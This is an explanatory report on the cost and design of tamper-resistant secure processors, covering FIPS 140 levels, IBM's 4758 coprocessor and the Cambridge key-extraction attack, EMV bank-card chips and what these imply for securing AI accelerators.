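# Secure processors and hardware tamper resistance: why they cost more and why AI chips have only part of them

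## What tamper resistance is and where its cost comes from

A secure processor is designed to protect the code and data inside it from the machine's owner or operator as well as from outsiders. Manufacturers have sold such chips since the 1990s, mostly to guard cryptographic keys, and every modern bank card contains a small one. With an ordinary processor, anyone who has full control of the machine can read its memory and change its programs, and anyone with a soldering iron can do more. AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, have adopted the parts of this technology that resist hostile software but mostly lack the parts that resist a person who can open the machine. Adding those parts takes money and time and reduces speed, and these burdens scale very differently as sales grow.

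Security in these chips starts from a root of trust, the component whose key and code all other security checks rely on. In Nvidia's H100 accelerator, the root of trust relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms for enforcing AI rules. At start-up the chip accepts only firmware (its built-in low-level software) that carries a valid signature. It can then issue an attestation, a signed statement about which hardware and software is running. The attestation can contain hash values (short fingerprints of the software), configuration settings and the state of the chip's fuses, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard for devices that hold keys. A remote customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints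 with the expected ones, and only then sends confidential data. The data goes into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Cloud companies sell this arrangement as confidential computing.

Attestation depends on a signing key inside the chip staying secret. An attacker who opens the chip and reads the key can produce valid attestations on a laptop, and the customer will send their data to that laptop.

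### Evidence, resistance and response

*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives examples of several kinds of physical protection. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that someone opened the device, and a holographic seal across the edge of a lid is enough to provide it. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to open, for instance by encasing the circuits in hard, opaque epoxy. Tamper response acts during the attack. For example, a plastic film printed with a winding conductor surrounds the device, and a circuit erases the keys when a drill bit cuts the conductor. Some proposals for AI chips go further than erasing keys. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes an option to blow microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the chip.

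A seal needs no power, but someone has to inspect it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that inspections can only be so thorough and favors hardware that prevents the attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) supports using seals where inspectors have access and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately, because sealed enclosures probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism and could be ready sooner. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of loss. Finding a broken seal after the fact may be enough against an owner who faces a fine for altering a chip, but it doesn't help if a thief has already copied a key.

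Tamper response has the opposite problem, because the sensing circuit needs power even when the device is unplugged. Devices usually use a battery, which shortens their life, and *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) adds that the monitored meshes are also more sensitive to their surroundings. A newer approach uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a fingerprint that arises from tiny manufacturing variations. The device measures the capacitance between electrodes in its cover and derives its key from the result. Drilling through the cover changes the capacitance, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. The owner can therefore switch the device off completely, as *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) points out, although these designs still include a faster mechanism for attacks on a running device. Temperature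 and noise also shift the measured capacitance, so designers have to add error correction. The more drift the correction tolerates, the more damage an attacker may be able to do without destroying the key.

### The four levels of FIPS 140

Few buyers can test any of this themselves. FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, gives them a scale with four levels. A cryptographic module is a device or program that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary. A typical physical example is a hardware security module (HSM), a separate tamper-protected device that stores keys and computes with them. US federal agencies that need cryptography must use validated modules, and more than 1,000 have active certificates, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The first version of the standard dates from 1994 and the second, FIPS 140-2, from 2001. NIST's *Security Requirements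 for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) introduced the current version, FIPS 140-3, which kept the four levels and took its detailed requirements from the international standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list.

The physical requirements in the table below follow the summary in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a chipmaker's guide to the current standard. The counts of laboratory tests come from atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020).

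| Level | Physical requirement | Physical-security tests listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components with a standard protective coating | 14 |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal workings | 27 |
| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure; detection and erasure when someone opens a cover or door; protection against, or testing under, abnormal voltage and temperature | 68 |
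| 4 | Detection and erasure over the entire enclosure; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against induced faults | 77 |

The number of tests in the whole standard, which also covers software, user authentication and documentation, rises only from 366 at Level 1 to 501 at Level 4. Physical security accounts for 63 of the 135 additional tests.

At Level 3 the module must erase its unencrypted keys as soon as a door opens or a cover comes off. Any ventilation slits must block a probe, and NIST's 2001 text gives the example of at least one 90-degree bend. The walls must be strong but don't need sensors, so an attacker who gets through one carefully enough may never trigger the erasure.

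Level 4 closes that gap. The 2001 text requires an envelope that detects cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving, and a circuit that monitors the envelope continuously while the module contains unencrypted keys. Voltage and temperature also matter because an attacker can push either outside the chip's normal operating range to defeat its other defences. A single-chip module can instead use a much simpler protection, a coating so hard and well bonded that prying it off or dissolving it will probably ruin the chip. This exemption does not cover expansion boards with several chips, so an AI accelerator sold as a board, with its own memory and power circuits, would presumably need the full envelope.

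### Which attacker?

A certificate at any level does not guarantee that a particular module is secure, as NIST warns. NIST describes the primary goal as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. Both the cost and the gain depend on who is attacking, so a product needs a threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks the product claims to withstand. Ansari criticises writers on AI governance for treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. The survey instead separates attackers into three tiers.

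- **Commercial evaders** want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of the system, by modifying poorly protected firmware or disguising the work that a chip is doing. Signed firmware and a properly enforced secure start-up can stop them in principle, and high-end accelerators already have these in some form.
- **Well-resourced groups** outside government can add selective physical attacks. They can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes with a key, and work out the key from the variations. They can also disturb the supply voltage at the right instant so that a licence check fails. Commercially available equipment is sufficient for such measurements.
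- **States** have laboratories that can strip a chip's package, place probes on its internal wires and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. They may also be able to insert a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

A device can be secure against the first tier but have no defence against the second. Confidential computing is close to this, since its suppliers generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models. By contrast, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. The 2001 and 2019 FIPS documents give examples of attackers, but neither mentions a foreign intelligence service. The 2001 edition lists hackers, organised crime and economic competitors, and the 2019 edition replaces organised crime with political activists.

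For states, Ansari considers it enough that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find later. The argument is that a country would have to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, which is economically implausible. This holds for a state that wants to free its own chips from a compute limit, but it is much weaker for the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights are the same on every machine that runs the model, so opening one machine could be enough. Because the same attacker can be tolerable in one case and disastrous in another, "tamper-proof" means very little until the seller names both the tier and what is at stake.

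### Where the cost comes from

The cost premium is how much more a secure processor costs its buyer than an equally useful ordinary one. Part of it comes from one-off spending on design, testing and certification, which the manufacturer spreads over all units sold. Official fees are a minor part of that spending. NIST's review fee for a new module was $10,000 at Levels 2 to 4 from October 2018, according to atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2018), and the testing laboratory charges separately. Engineering costs far more. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) reports that the IBM team behind the first Level 4 device wrote nearly 1,000 pages of documentation for its validation. That evidence is old, and the requirements have since changed. FIPS 140-3 no longer requires a formal mathematical model at Level 4, but atsec counts 501 tests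 at that level, up from 389 under the previous standard.

Every unit also needs extra parts, such as the sensing film, the erasure circuit and perhaps a battery. Preventing circuits from leaking their keys through power use takes extra chip area, electricity and design effort, and Ansari suspects that published designs for tiny security blocks on AI chips do not account for this.

Tamper resistance can also slow a chip. Encrypting data on its way to memory or to another chip takes additional work. Enclosures that keep probes out also tend to trap heat, and a chip that cannot shed its heat has to run slower. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says existing enclosures could be reused on AI accelerators, provided the heat problem is solved.

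Tamper-resistant hardware also has upkeep costs that buyers can easily overlook. Batteries run down. Under FIPS 140-2, opening a device for maintenance must erase its unencrypted keys, even if a technician only needs to replace a part. A false alarm triggers the same response as a real attack, and if that response destroys the chip, the owner has to buy another.

The last source of cost is delay. The Aegis Secure Key 3.0 module from Apricorn, a maker of encrypted storage devices, was listed as under laboratory test from 8 November 2024 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, 2026). It entered the government's queue almost 17 months later, on 31 March 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, 2026). Even after the fee is paid, a report in that queue waits until reviewers are free, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. One product proves little about the average, but a faster chip may be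 on sale after 17 months.

A simple formula puts these costs together:

premium per unit = one-off cost / units sold + extra parts + price × share of performance lost + upkeep

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the terms. In this example, an accelerator costs $30,000, and its protection costs $50 million to design and certify. The protection adds $200 of parts to each unit and slows it by 5%, a loss worth $1,500. Each year, a false alarm ruins one unit in 200. Over four years of service, each unit has a 2% risk of a $30,000 loss, or an expected $600 of upkeep.

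| Units sold | One-off cost per unit | Extra parts | Lost speed | Upkeep | Premium per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $200 | $1,500 | $600 | $7,300 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $200 | $1,500 | $600 | $2,800 |
| 10 million | $5 | $200 | $1,500 | $600 | $2,305 |

Higher volume reduces only the first term, the one-off cost per unit. Increasing production from 10,000 units to 100,000 saves $4,500 per unit, but a further hundredfold increase saves only $495. In this example, the one-off cost per unit falls below the cost of lost speed at about 33,000 units. Beyond that point, recovering the lost speed can save the buyer more than increasing volume can. Mass production may also make the parts somewhat cheaper, which the table ignores.

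The speed term also grows with the price of the chip. A 5% loss of performance costs 50 cents on a $10 chip and $1,500 on a $30,000 chip. The formula underestimates the cost of large losses, because a buyer who loses a share *s* of performance needs 1/(1 − *s*) times as many chips to do the same work. On the $30,000 chip, a 5% loss really costs $1,579 instead of $1,500, but a 30% loss costs about $12,900, while the formula gives $9,000.

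Delay fits into the same term. If chips at a given price become 30% faster each year (again an invented figure), a secure version that arrives six months late is about 12% slower than the ordinary chip then on sale. On a $30,000 accelerator, that lost performance is worth roughly $3,700, more than twice the cost of the 5% slowdown, and selling more units does not reduce the loss per chip.

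## IBM's 4758 coprocessor: a processor that erases its secrets when opened

The IBM 4758 is a plug-in server card that contains a small computer in a sealed package and erases its keys when someone breaks in. Banks used it to protect the keys behind cash-machine PINs. IBM introduced the card in August 1997, according to its security policy in the sec-certs archive. NIST's *Certificate #35* (1998), dated 25 November, placed it at Level 4 of the FIPS 140 standard, which no device had reached before. Banks that required the certificate therefore had to wait 15 months after the card's introduction.

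The research took much longer. Weingart, one of the card's engineers, dates the start of IBM's effort to 1983 in the slides *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) traces the card back to a 1980s project against software piracy. The researchers were able to build a product because another IBM group happened to need a successor to its existing cryptographic card. They called this a "unique and perhaps nonrepeatable opportunity". IBM had thus paid for more than a decade of research before the 4758 had any customers, and an established product line then gave the researchers the budget to finish it.

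### The sealed package

Weingart draws the package as a series of layers. An inner cover encloses the circuit board. A thin membrane printed with an electrical circuit surrounds the cover, followed by a polyurethane filling and then a metal shield. Power and data pass through a flexible cable. Only the chip that communicates with the host server sits outside the seal.

Damage to the printed circuit sets off the alarm. IBM (1999) says in the card's general manual that the film can detect very small holes and erosion.

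The hardest question in the hardware validation was how small a hole the package had to detect. Read literally, Level 4 required it to detect every hole, however small, which a laboratory cannot test. Smith and colleagues negotiated with their laboratory and NIST until everyone accepted a specification based on the best drilling techniques then available, so a Level 4 certificate from 1998 covers only attacks with the tools of that time.

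The package was also hard to manufacture. Weingart notes that earlier membranes either gave too little protection or could not go into production. Smith and colleagues found that learning to build the package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it. This expense is easy to miss in a parts list because plastic film and polyurethane are cheap.

### The sensors and the memory

Attackers can use methods other than drilling, so the card also has sensors for temperature, voltage and radiation. Weingart lists two sets of limits for temperature and voltage. The card resets if a reading leaves the normal operating range, and treats the event as tampering if the reading goes far enough to risk damage. A low battery produces a warning, while a dead battery counts as tampering.

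The most sensitive secrets are stored in eight kilobytes of memory that needs constant power from the server or the batteries. When an alarm goes off, a circuit cuts the power to this memory and connects its supply line to ground, which drains the remaining charge. The circuit works without software because the designers judged a software response too slow and unreliable.

Cutting the power doesn't always erase a memory chip, because under some conditions, such as extreme cold, the chip keeps traces of its contents. The temperature and radiation sensors therefore also protect the erasure, since they have to set off the alarm while the memory can still be erased.

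The card stores programs and application data in two megabytes of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. During an attack, the card may not have enough energy to erase the flash. Software therefore encrypts the sensitive data there and keeps the encryption key in the battery-backed memory, so that erasing the key makes that data unreadable.

Each card also generates its own initial secret, so an attacker who destroys several cards while learning how to open them gets no secret that unlocks the next one.

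The owner has to handle the card carefully because its tamper detection is active from the moment it leaves the factory. In storage, fresh batteries should last more than three years, but a card that loses all power destroys its secrets and stops working. IBM warned buyers in a 2004 data sheet that shipping, storing or using a card outside set limits of temperature, humidity and air pressure would permanently disable it.

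IBM holds keys that could return a card to its factory state after its tamper response has been triggered, but refuses to use them because it cannot know what an attacker may have changed. The owner therefore loses the card even if the alarm was false.

### Starting up in stages

Physical protection is of little use if the card will run any program that someone loads into it. The 4758 has four layers of software:

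- **Layer 0** is a small start-up program in permanent memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
- **Layer 1** is a larger start-up program, which IBM can update.
- **Layer 2** is the operating system.
- **Layer 3** is the application, such as a bank's PIN-checking software.

When someone loads new code into a layer, the card checks that the layer's owner has signed it. Each time the card starts, Layer 0 tests the basic hardware and confirms that Layer 1 is intact before handing over control. Layer 1 then tests the remaining hardware and checks the software above it.

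These checks would not stop a faulty application from altering the start-up code later. The designers therefore added a ratchet lock, whose setting can only go up until the card restarts. A separate small processor uses the current setting to control access to parts of the memory. The start-up code raises the setting before it passes control to the next program. By the time the banking application runs, it can neither overwrite the start-up code nor read that code's secrets, even if the application was written maliciously. However, the card cannot repair corrupted software while running, because no later program has the access needed to do so.

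The owner of one layer never needs to see the code in the next, so a bank can run its own application without showing it to IBM. The card can still prove to a remote party what software it contains. At the factory it creates a key pair, and IBM certifies the public key. The card signs reports about its software, and the remote party checks them against the certificate. This is an early form of the attestation that AI accelerators now offer. In the second version of the card, the designers extended this attestation to cover the operating system and the application.

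Smith and colleagues also had to prove mathematically that the start-up software kept its security rules, even through power failures and alarms. They used an automated theorem prover. The proof work alone was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses, and it revealed many unnecessary checks in an otherwise sound program.

### The price in speed

The first 4758 had a 66 MHz 486-class processor, a design Intel had launched in 1989, and 4 MB of working memory. The cheapest RS/6000 workstation in IBM's US price list of February 1998 cost $5,900 and had a 200 MHz processor and 64 MB of memory (IBM, 1998). The card had a third of that clock speed and a sixteenth of the memory.

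A second version of the card, released in 2000, had a 99 MHz processor. PC chips running at 1,000 MHz were available by then, and the servers for which IBM (2001) listed the Level 4 card as an option ran at 250 to 450 MHz. The difference in performance was larger than the difference in clock speed, because the newer processors also did more work in each cycle.

Heat is part of the reason. Polyurethane conducts heat poorly, and a vent or a metal heat sink reaching through the membrane would give an attacker a way in. Dyer and colleagues report that heat limited how fast they could run the components inside, but they don't say by how much. Heat probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the second version ran 50% faster than the first and still met Level 4. The designers also wanted a PC-compatible chip so that programmers could develop and test software on a standard PC.

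The card also lost speed for reasons unrelated to heat. To keep the host server away from sensitive data, the designers separated the card's internal and external data paths, which slowed data transfer. Mandatory tests of the random-number generator added more than 20 seconds to each startup.

Banks could accept a slow processor because they used it only for operations that involved secret keys. The server did all the other work at its usual speed. Dedicated circuits on the card handled the heaviest cryptographic operations. One encrypted up to 22.5 megabytes per second with DES, the standard cipher of the time, and another performed about 20 public-key operations per second.

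An AI accelerator has no such easy division, because the model and the data it processes take up most of the chip's memory and computing power. It also produces far more heat. A 486 gives off a few watts, whereas Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

### The same card with cheaper protection

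IBM sold each version of the 4758 in two models that differed in physical security. The first version came as Model 001, certified at Level 4, and Model 013, certified at Level 3. The second came as Model 002 at Level 4 and Model 023 at Level 3. IBM's 1999 manual compares Models 001 and 013.

| | Model 001 (Level 4) | Model 013 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a break-in | Film with a printed circuit, plus polyurethane filling | Circuit connected to the fasteners of the steel case |
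| Radiation sensor | Yes | No |
| Processor | 66 MHz, 486 class | 66 MHz, 486 class |
| Working memory | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Storage temperature | 10 to 65 °C | 1 to 60 °C |
| Minimum air pressure in transport | 500 mbar | None specified |

The alarm on a Model 013 goes off when someone opens the case in the usual way, but an attacker might avoid it by cutting through the steel and leaving the fasteners alone.

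The second pair is just as closely matched. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* (2000), a copy of the official entry, lists NIST's ratings for Model 023 as Level 3 for physical security and Level 4 in all eight other areas. The price difference between the two models would therefore be a nearly direct measure of what the stronger package cost a buyer.

No list price was found for any of the four models. IBM's manual and data sheets refer buyers to sales representatives. The manual describes the Level 3 protection as "more economical" but gives no amount.

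Even with both prices, the difference between them would mainly reflect the membrane, the filling and the difficulty of manufacturing them. It would leave out the speed that buyers gave up, because the cheaper model used the same slow processor. NIST also rated the cheaper model's software at Level 4, which suggests that it shared the expense of the formal proof, so the difference would probably leave out that expense too.

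Smith and colleagues, who designed the 4758, worried that Level 3 was "too soft", since a device could meet it just by being filled with resin, while Level 4 might cost too much for applications of low or moderate value. They proposed a "Level 3½" that would keep the sensing envelope but allow undetected holes 10 to 100 times larger. They thought this would allow a good design without Level 4's "extreme manufacturing requirements", but NIST kept the four levels.

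Buyers who wanted to write their own programs for the card faced further expense. The card had an unfamiliar operating system, and IBM supplied the programming tools only under special contracts, usually with paid consulting. Dyer and colleagues thought a more familiar environment might have led to wider use. They also concluded that they had given customers more security options than necessary.

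### Prices and buyers

Some prices for the 4758's successors are public. *A Few More Power Systems Features in Last Week's Blitz* (Morgan, 2010) reported that in April 2010 IBM introduced a new Level 4 card for its Power servers, at $11,000 for the smaller machines and $14,408 for the larger ones. In the same announcement, 32 gigabytes of server memory cost $6,390. The cards had the same functions but fitted different machines, for reasons that Morgan called mysterious.

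A 31% price difference for the same functions suggests that IBM set the price partly by what the customer could afford. The list price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of production, though it shows that some buyers would pay more than $10,000 for a tamper-responding card.

Those buyers had small secrets that protected large sums. IBM's 2004 data sheet mentions servers that check PINs for cash machines and shop payments, and organisations that issue digital certificates. The 1999 manual adds postage meters, whose users could profit from tampering with them. The manual recommends Level 4 for important certificate issuers and for equipment that skilled attackers may target, and describes Level 3 as suitable where tampering is less likely or a loss would do less damage.

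IBM still sells the line. The current card is the 4770, called the CEX8S when installed in a mainframe. IBM's *How to Order* page refers buyers to its representatives, and sales figures for the line don't appear to be public. The z17, IBM's latest mainframe, can hold up to 60 of these modules. For a sense of scale, a thousand full z17s would hold 60,000, though many owners presumably install far fewer.

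Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4 in April 2025, well under 1% of all modules with active certificates. All four came from IBM or a company called Private Machines. IBM had already described its card as one of very few at that level in 1999, so a broad market has not developed in the quarter century since.

The small number has at least two possible explanations. Most security modules probably sit in guarded rooms, where an attacker would have little time to drill, so their owners may see no need for Level 4. Other owners might want it but find it too expensive, as Smith and colleagues feared. Either way, the makers have to recover their one-off costs from few customers.

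A thin market also makes it harder for others to learn from existing products. IBM's researchers published the 4758's design in detail, but Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how current Level 4 devices resist tampering, and they suspect that the vendors rely partly on secrecy. A company that wanted similar protection for AI chips might have to repeat much of the work or license it from one of two suppliers.

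### The Cambridge attack

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted secret keys from a 4758 without opening it. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM banking application that ran on the card.

A bank has more keys than the card can hold, so CCA stores most of them on the host server, encrypted under a master key that stays inside the card. Each stored key has a type, which determines what the card will do with it. For example, a key for checking PINs should not work in a command that decrypts ordinary data.

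Bond and Clayton found that these rules had gaps. Someone with permission to load keys could combine permitted commands in a sequence IBM had not foreseen. The card would then export valuable keys in a form that the researchers could decrypt with inexpensive equipment. Every command was valid, so the membrane and sensors had nothing to detect.

The attack required an insider's permissions. A thief who stole the card without them would still have had to get through its sealed package. But banks buy such cards partly because they don't fully trust their own staff, so insiders are among the attackers that matter most to them.

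The Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and Layers 0 and 1, the two start-up programs, but not CCA. The formal proof concerned the same low-level software. Smith and colleagues had pointed out in 1999 that the standard had no rules on software attacks comparable to its rules on physical attacks. They suggested that the top level might require a team of experts to try to break the software by any means, as laboratories already did with the hardware. Such a test might have found the gaps if it had included CCA.

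The hardware had worked as intended, and new hardware running the same software would have had the same weakness. But customers could easily blame the hardware. In December 2001, a customer posting as phil on a mailing list for users of IBM servers linked to the Cambridge researchers' page and hoped that another IBM card did not use the same hardware.

IBM could correct the software without replacing the cards because the designers had made every layer above the first updatable. By 2004, IBM's data sheet listed "refined key-typing" as a protection against misuse of the key management system. CCA ran on both the Level 3 and Level 4 models, so paying extra for the membrane did not protect a bank from this attack until it installed the correction.

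## Bank cards and game consoles: where tamper-resistant chips became cheap

In 2010, a successor to IBM's 4758 cost at least $11,000. In 2015, an American bank could buy a payment card with a tamper-resistant chip for about a dollar. The chip does far less work than IBM's card, but it has no guarded room or battery to protect it, and anyone who carries it can take it apart. Game consoles are similarly exposed, because their makers sell them to the people most likely to attack them.

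### How a card chip protects its key

A magnetic stripe carries the same account data at every purchase, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. Chip cards follow a technical standard called EMV (for Europay, Mastercard and Visa). Each card holds a secret key and uses it to compute a one-time code for each purchase. A thief who records one code can't use it again, and making a counterfeit would require the key inside the chip. According to Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, the one-time codes make counterfeiting virtually impossible.

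A typical card chip has a mesh of fine metal wires in its top layers. The chip checks that signals still pass through the mesh, and stops working if an attacker cuts the wires to reach the circuits below. Light sensors detect when someone removes the opaque package or fires a laser at the circuits to cause errors. Voltage sensors detect attempts to cause errors through the power supply. The chip also encrypts its memory, so a probe that gets past the mesh picks up scrambled data.

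Some card chips from the German chipmaker Infineon go further by encrypting data along its entire path through the chip and using two processors to monitor continuously for errors, according to the trade news site Evertiq. If a laser disturbs one processor, its results no longer match the other's.

A bank card draws its power from the shop's terminal, so its sensors don't work when it is out of the terminal. An attacker can grind down the unpowered chip without being detected, whereas the 4758, which has a battery, would erase its keys. The card therefore depends mainly on tamper resistance and can respond to tampering only while it is running. Leaving out the battery makes the card cheaper, and banks never have to replace a card because its battery has run out.

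### The price of a card

CPI Card Group, a large American card manufacturer, sold its cards for an average of $1.05 in 2015 and 97 cents at the end of 2016, according to Digital Transactions' *A Ripening EMV Migration Catches up to Cardmaker CPI Card Group* (2017). Those prices include the plastic and the printing, so the chip cost less.

*The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Alter and Neumann, 2015), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that a chip card cost up to ten times as much to make as a magnetic-stripe card. If a stripe card cost about 10 cents, the premium was at most about 90 cents. That is little compared with the money in a bank account, whereas few buyers would accept a tenfold increase in the price of a server.

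High production volume keeps the price of these chips down. Manufacturers shipped 2.94 billion chip payment cards in 2025, according to ABI Research's *Smart Card Shipments to Reach 8.46 Billion by 2030*. They also shipped more than 4 billion SIM cards and nearly 650 million government identity cards, which use similar chips. By the end of 2025, over 15.6 billion EMV cards were in circulation, according to EMVCo (2026), which maintains the EMV standard. Four companies (NXP, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Samsung) took 74% of the revenue from secure chips in the first half of 2025, so each can spread its research costs over several large markets.

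### How laboratories test the chips

The payment industry relies on Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. Infineon's *Public Security Target* (2024) places one family of the company's chips at EAL6+, with resistance to attackers of "high attack potential".

That phrase has a numerical meaning. Evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise and other resources it takes. An attack that only an expert can develop, for example, gets five points for expertise. In slides for a conference on cryptographic modules, Slegers puts the limit of the strongest attacker at 31 points. A chip passes at this level if the laboratory finds no practical attack that scores below 31.

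The evaluators score the work of developing an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. The difficulty of repeating an attack matters a great deal to a bank because each card has its own key. A thief who spends six months extracting one key can steal from only one account, which the bank can close.

The guidance for these scores, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on evaluators' experience and advice from the smart-card industry, whereas the drilling rules for the 4758 depended on a single negotiation. Other products seldom go through such testing. By Slegers's count, smart cards account for more than 90% of the certified products listed at the highest level of vulnerability analysis.

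Manufacturers can also reuse the results of security evaluations. *EMVCo Certification*, a guide from the test-equipment company Keysight, describes evaluating the chip first, then its operating system, then the finished card. Each later evaluation builds on the earlier results, and EMVCo recognises Common Criteria results for the chip, so a laboratory doesn't have to attack the same chip again for each new card design.

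EMVCo recognises 78 testing laboratories and had approved or evaluated 11,627 products by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That total includes terminals and software as well as chips.

Public figures for the price and length of a chip evaluation are scarce, but the price should matter little to a card buyer. If designing and certifying a chip cost $50 million, the invented figure used earlier for an AI accelerator, spreading that over 2.94 billion cards would add less than two cents per card. A manufacturer with only a tenth of the market would have to add 17 cents per card to recover the cost in the first year, and much less if it sold the design for several years.

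### The rule that made Americans buy

Much of the world had used chip cards for many years while Americans still swiped magnetic stripes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016). Alter and Neumann attribute the US delay to the cost of replacing an estimated 1.2 billion cards and 12 million shop terminals. Upgrading a terminal cost between $200 and $1,000. Fraud on credit cards and signature debit cards was only about $10 per $10,000 spent, and the card companies had chosen to absorb it.

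The cost of switching to chips and the losses from fraud also fell on different companies. Banks that issued cards generally paid for counterfeit purchases, but a chip can't prevent one unless the shop has a terminal that reads it. Retailers faced a bill of $8.65 billion for the switch, according to Fortune's *Retailers face $8.65 billion bill for new generation of credit cards* (2015), but most of the benefit would have gone to the banks.

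Visa started the American move to chip cards in 2011, according to its *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019). Visa and Mastercard then set a deadline of 1 October 2015. From that day, a shop that could read only the stripe generally paid for counterfeit fraud involving a chip card, and a bank that had issued a stripe-only card paid if the shop had a chip terminal. Banks and shops therefore each had a reason to adopt chips without waiting for the other.

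The card networks set this rule themselves. At a hearing reported in NFIB's *Retailers, Legislators Debate Merits Of Chip-Enabled Card Technology*, Steve Chabot, who chaired the US House Small Business Committee, described the transition as "motivated by the private sector, not by any government regulation". The networks could enforce the rule because they already decided who paid for each disputed purchase.

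Adoption followed quickly, as figures from Visa (2019) show.

| | September 2015 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US merchant locations accepting chip cards | 392,000 | 3.7 million |
| Active Visa chip cards in the US | 159 million | 521 million |
| Share of US payment volume on chip cards | – | 99% |

When a rule depends on certified equipment, buyers can lose money because of a shortage of testing capacity, as shops did in the first year. In March 2016, four out of five merchants had not switched on their chip readers, mainly because they were waiting for certification, according to *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year*. Some sued the card networks, arguing that the delay left them paying for fraud they were trying to prevent. Visa responded by temporarily exempting merchants from counterfeit losses under $25.

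The deadline also temporarily raised demand. CPI shipped 156.6 million chip cards in 2015, 139.9% more than the year before, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Once the larger banks had replaced their cards, orders fell, and CPI's profit dropped by 82.5% in 2016. A manufacturer that expands to meet such a deadline needs other customers afterwards.

### What happened to fraud

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell between September 2015 and March 2019 by 87% at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade and by 62% across all US merchants. The larger drop at upgraded merchants suggests that the chips caused much of the decline, although those merchants may also have improved their security in other ways.

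Total card fraud did not fall in the first year. The Federal Reserve (2018) measured it across the card networks:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Of which counterfeit cards | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Remote, such as online | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Total | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

A chip doesn't help when a customer types a card number into a website. Britain had already seen the same pattern. Alter and Neumann report that counterfeit fraud there fell by 56% between 2005 and 2013, but fraud on purchases made without the physical card rose by 79% between 2005 and 2008. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips can't account for all of the increase, but the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* attributes part of the change to criminals moving away from chip-protected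 purchases.

That report covers debit cards from larger banks. Counterfeits still made up 17.5% of fraud losses on these cards in 2023, compared with 54.3% for remote purchases and 22.2% for lost and stolen cards. A PIN makes a stolen card harder to use, but most American banks had decided against requiring one with the new chips. They worried customers would find a PIN inconvenient, as Alter and Neumann explain, and believed the chip already dealt with the larger problem of counterfeiting.

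By a rough calculation, the switch to chip cards would have paid for itself in a little over five years, ignoring replacement cards and the fraud that moved online. A premium of 95 cents on 1.2 billion cards comes to about $1.1 billion, and the retailers' bill brings the total to about $9.8 billion. If counterfeit fraud fell by 62% from $3 billion a year, the switch saved about $1.9 billion a year. The cards alone would have paid for themselves in about seven months, because most of the expense was in replacing the equipment around the chip.

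### The Xbox One: protection against the owner

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013. Console makers often earn little on the hardware and depend on selling games, so they lose income when owners run pirated copies. Owners who alter the software can also cheat in online games and drive away other players.

A console maker has to defend the machine against its owner, who can work on it at home for years. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the firmware company 3mdeb's notes on a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen, compares the job to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory.

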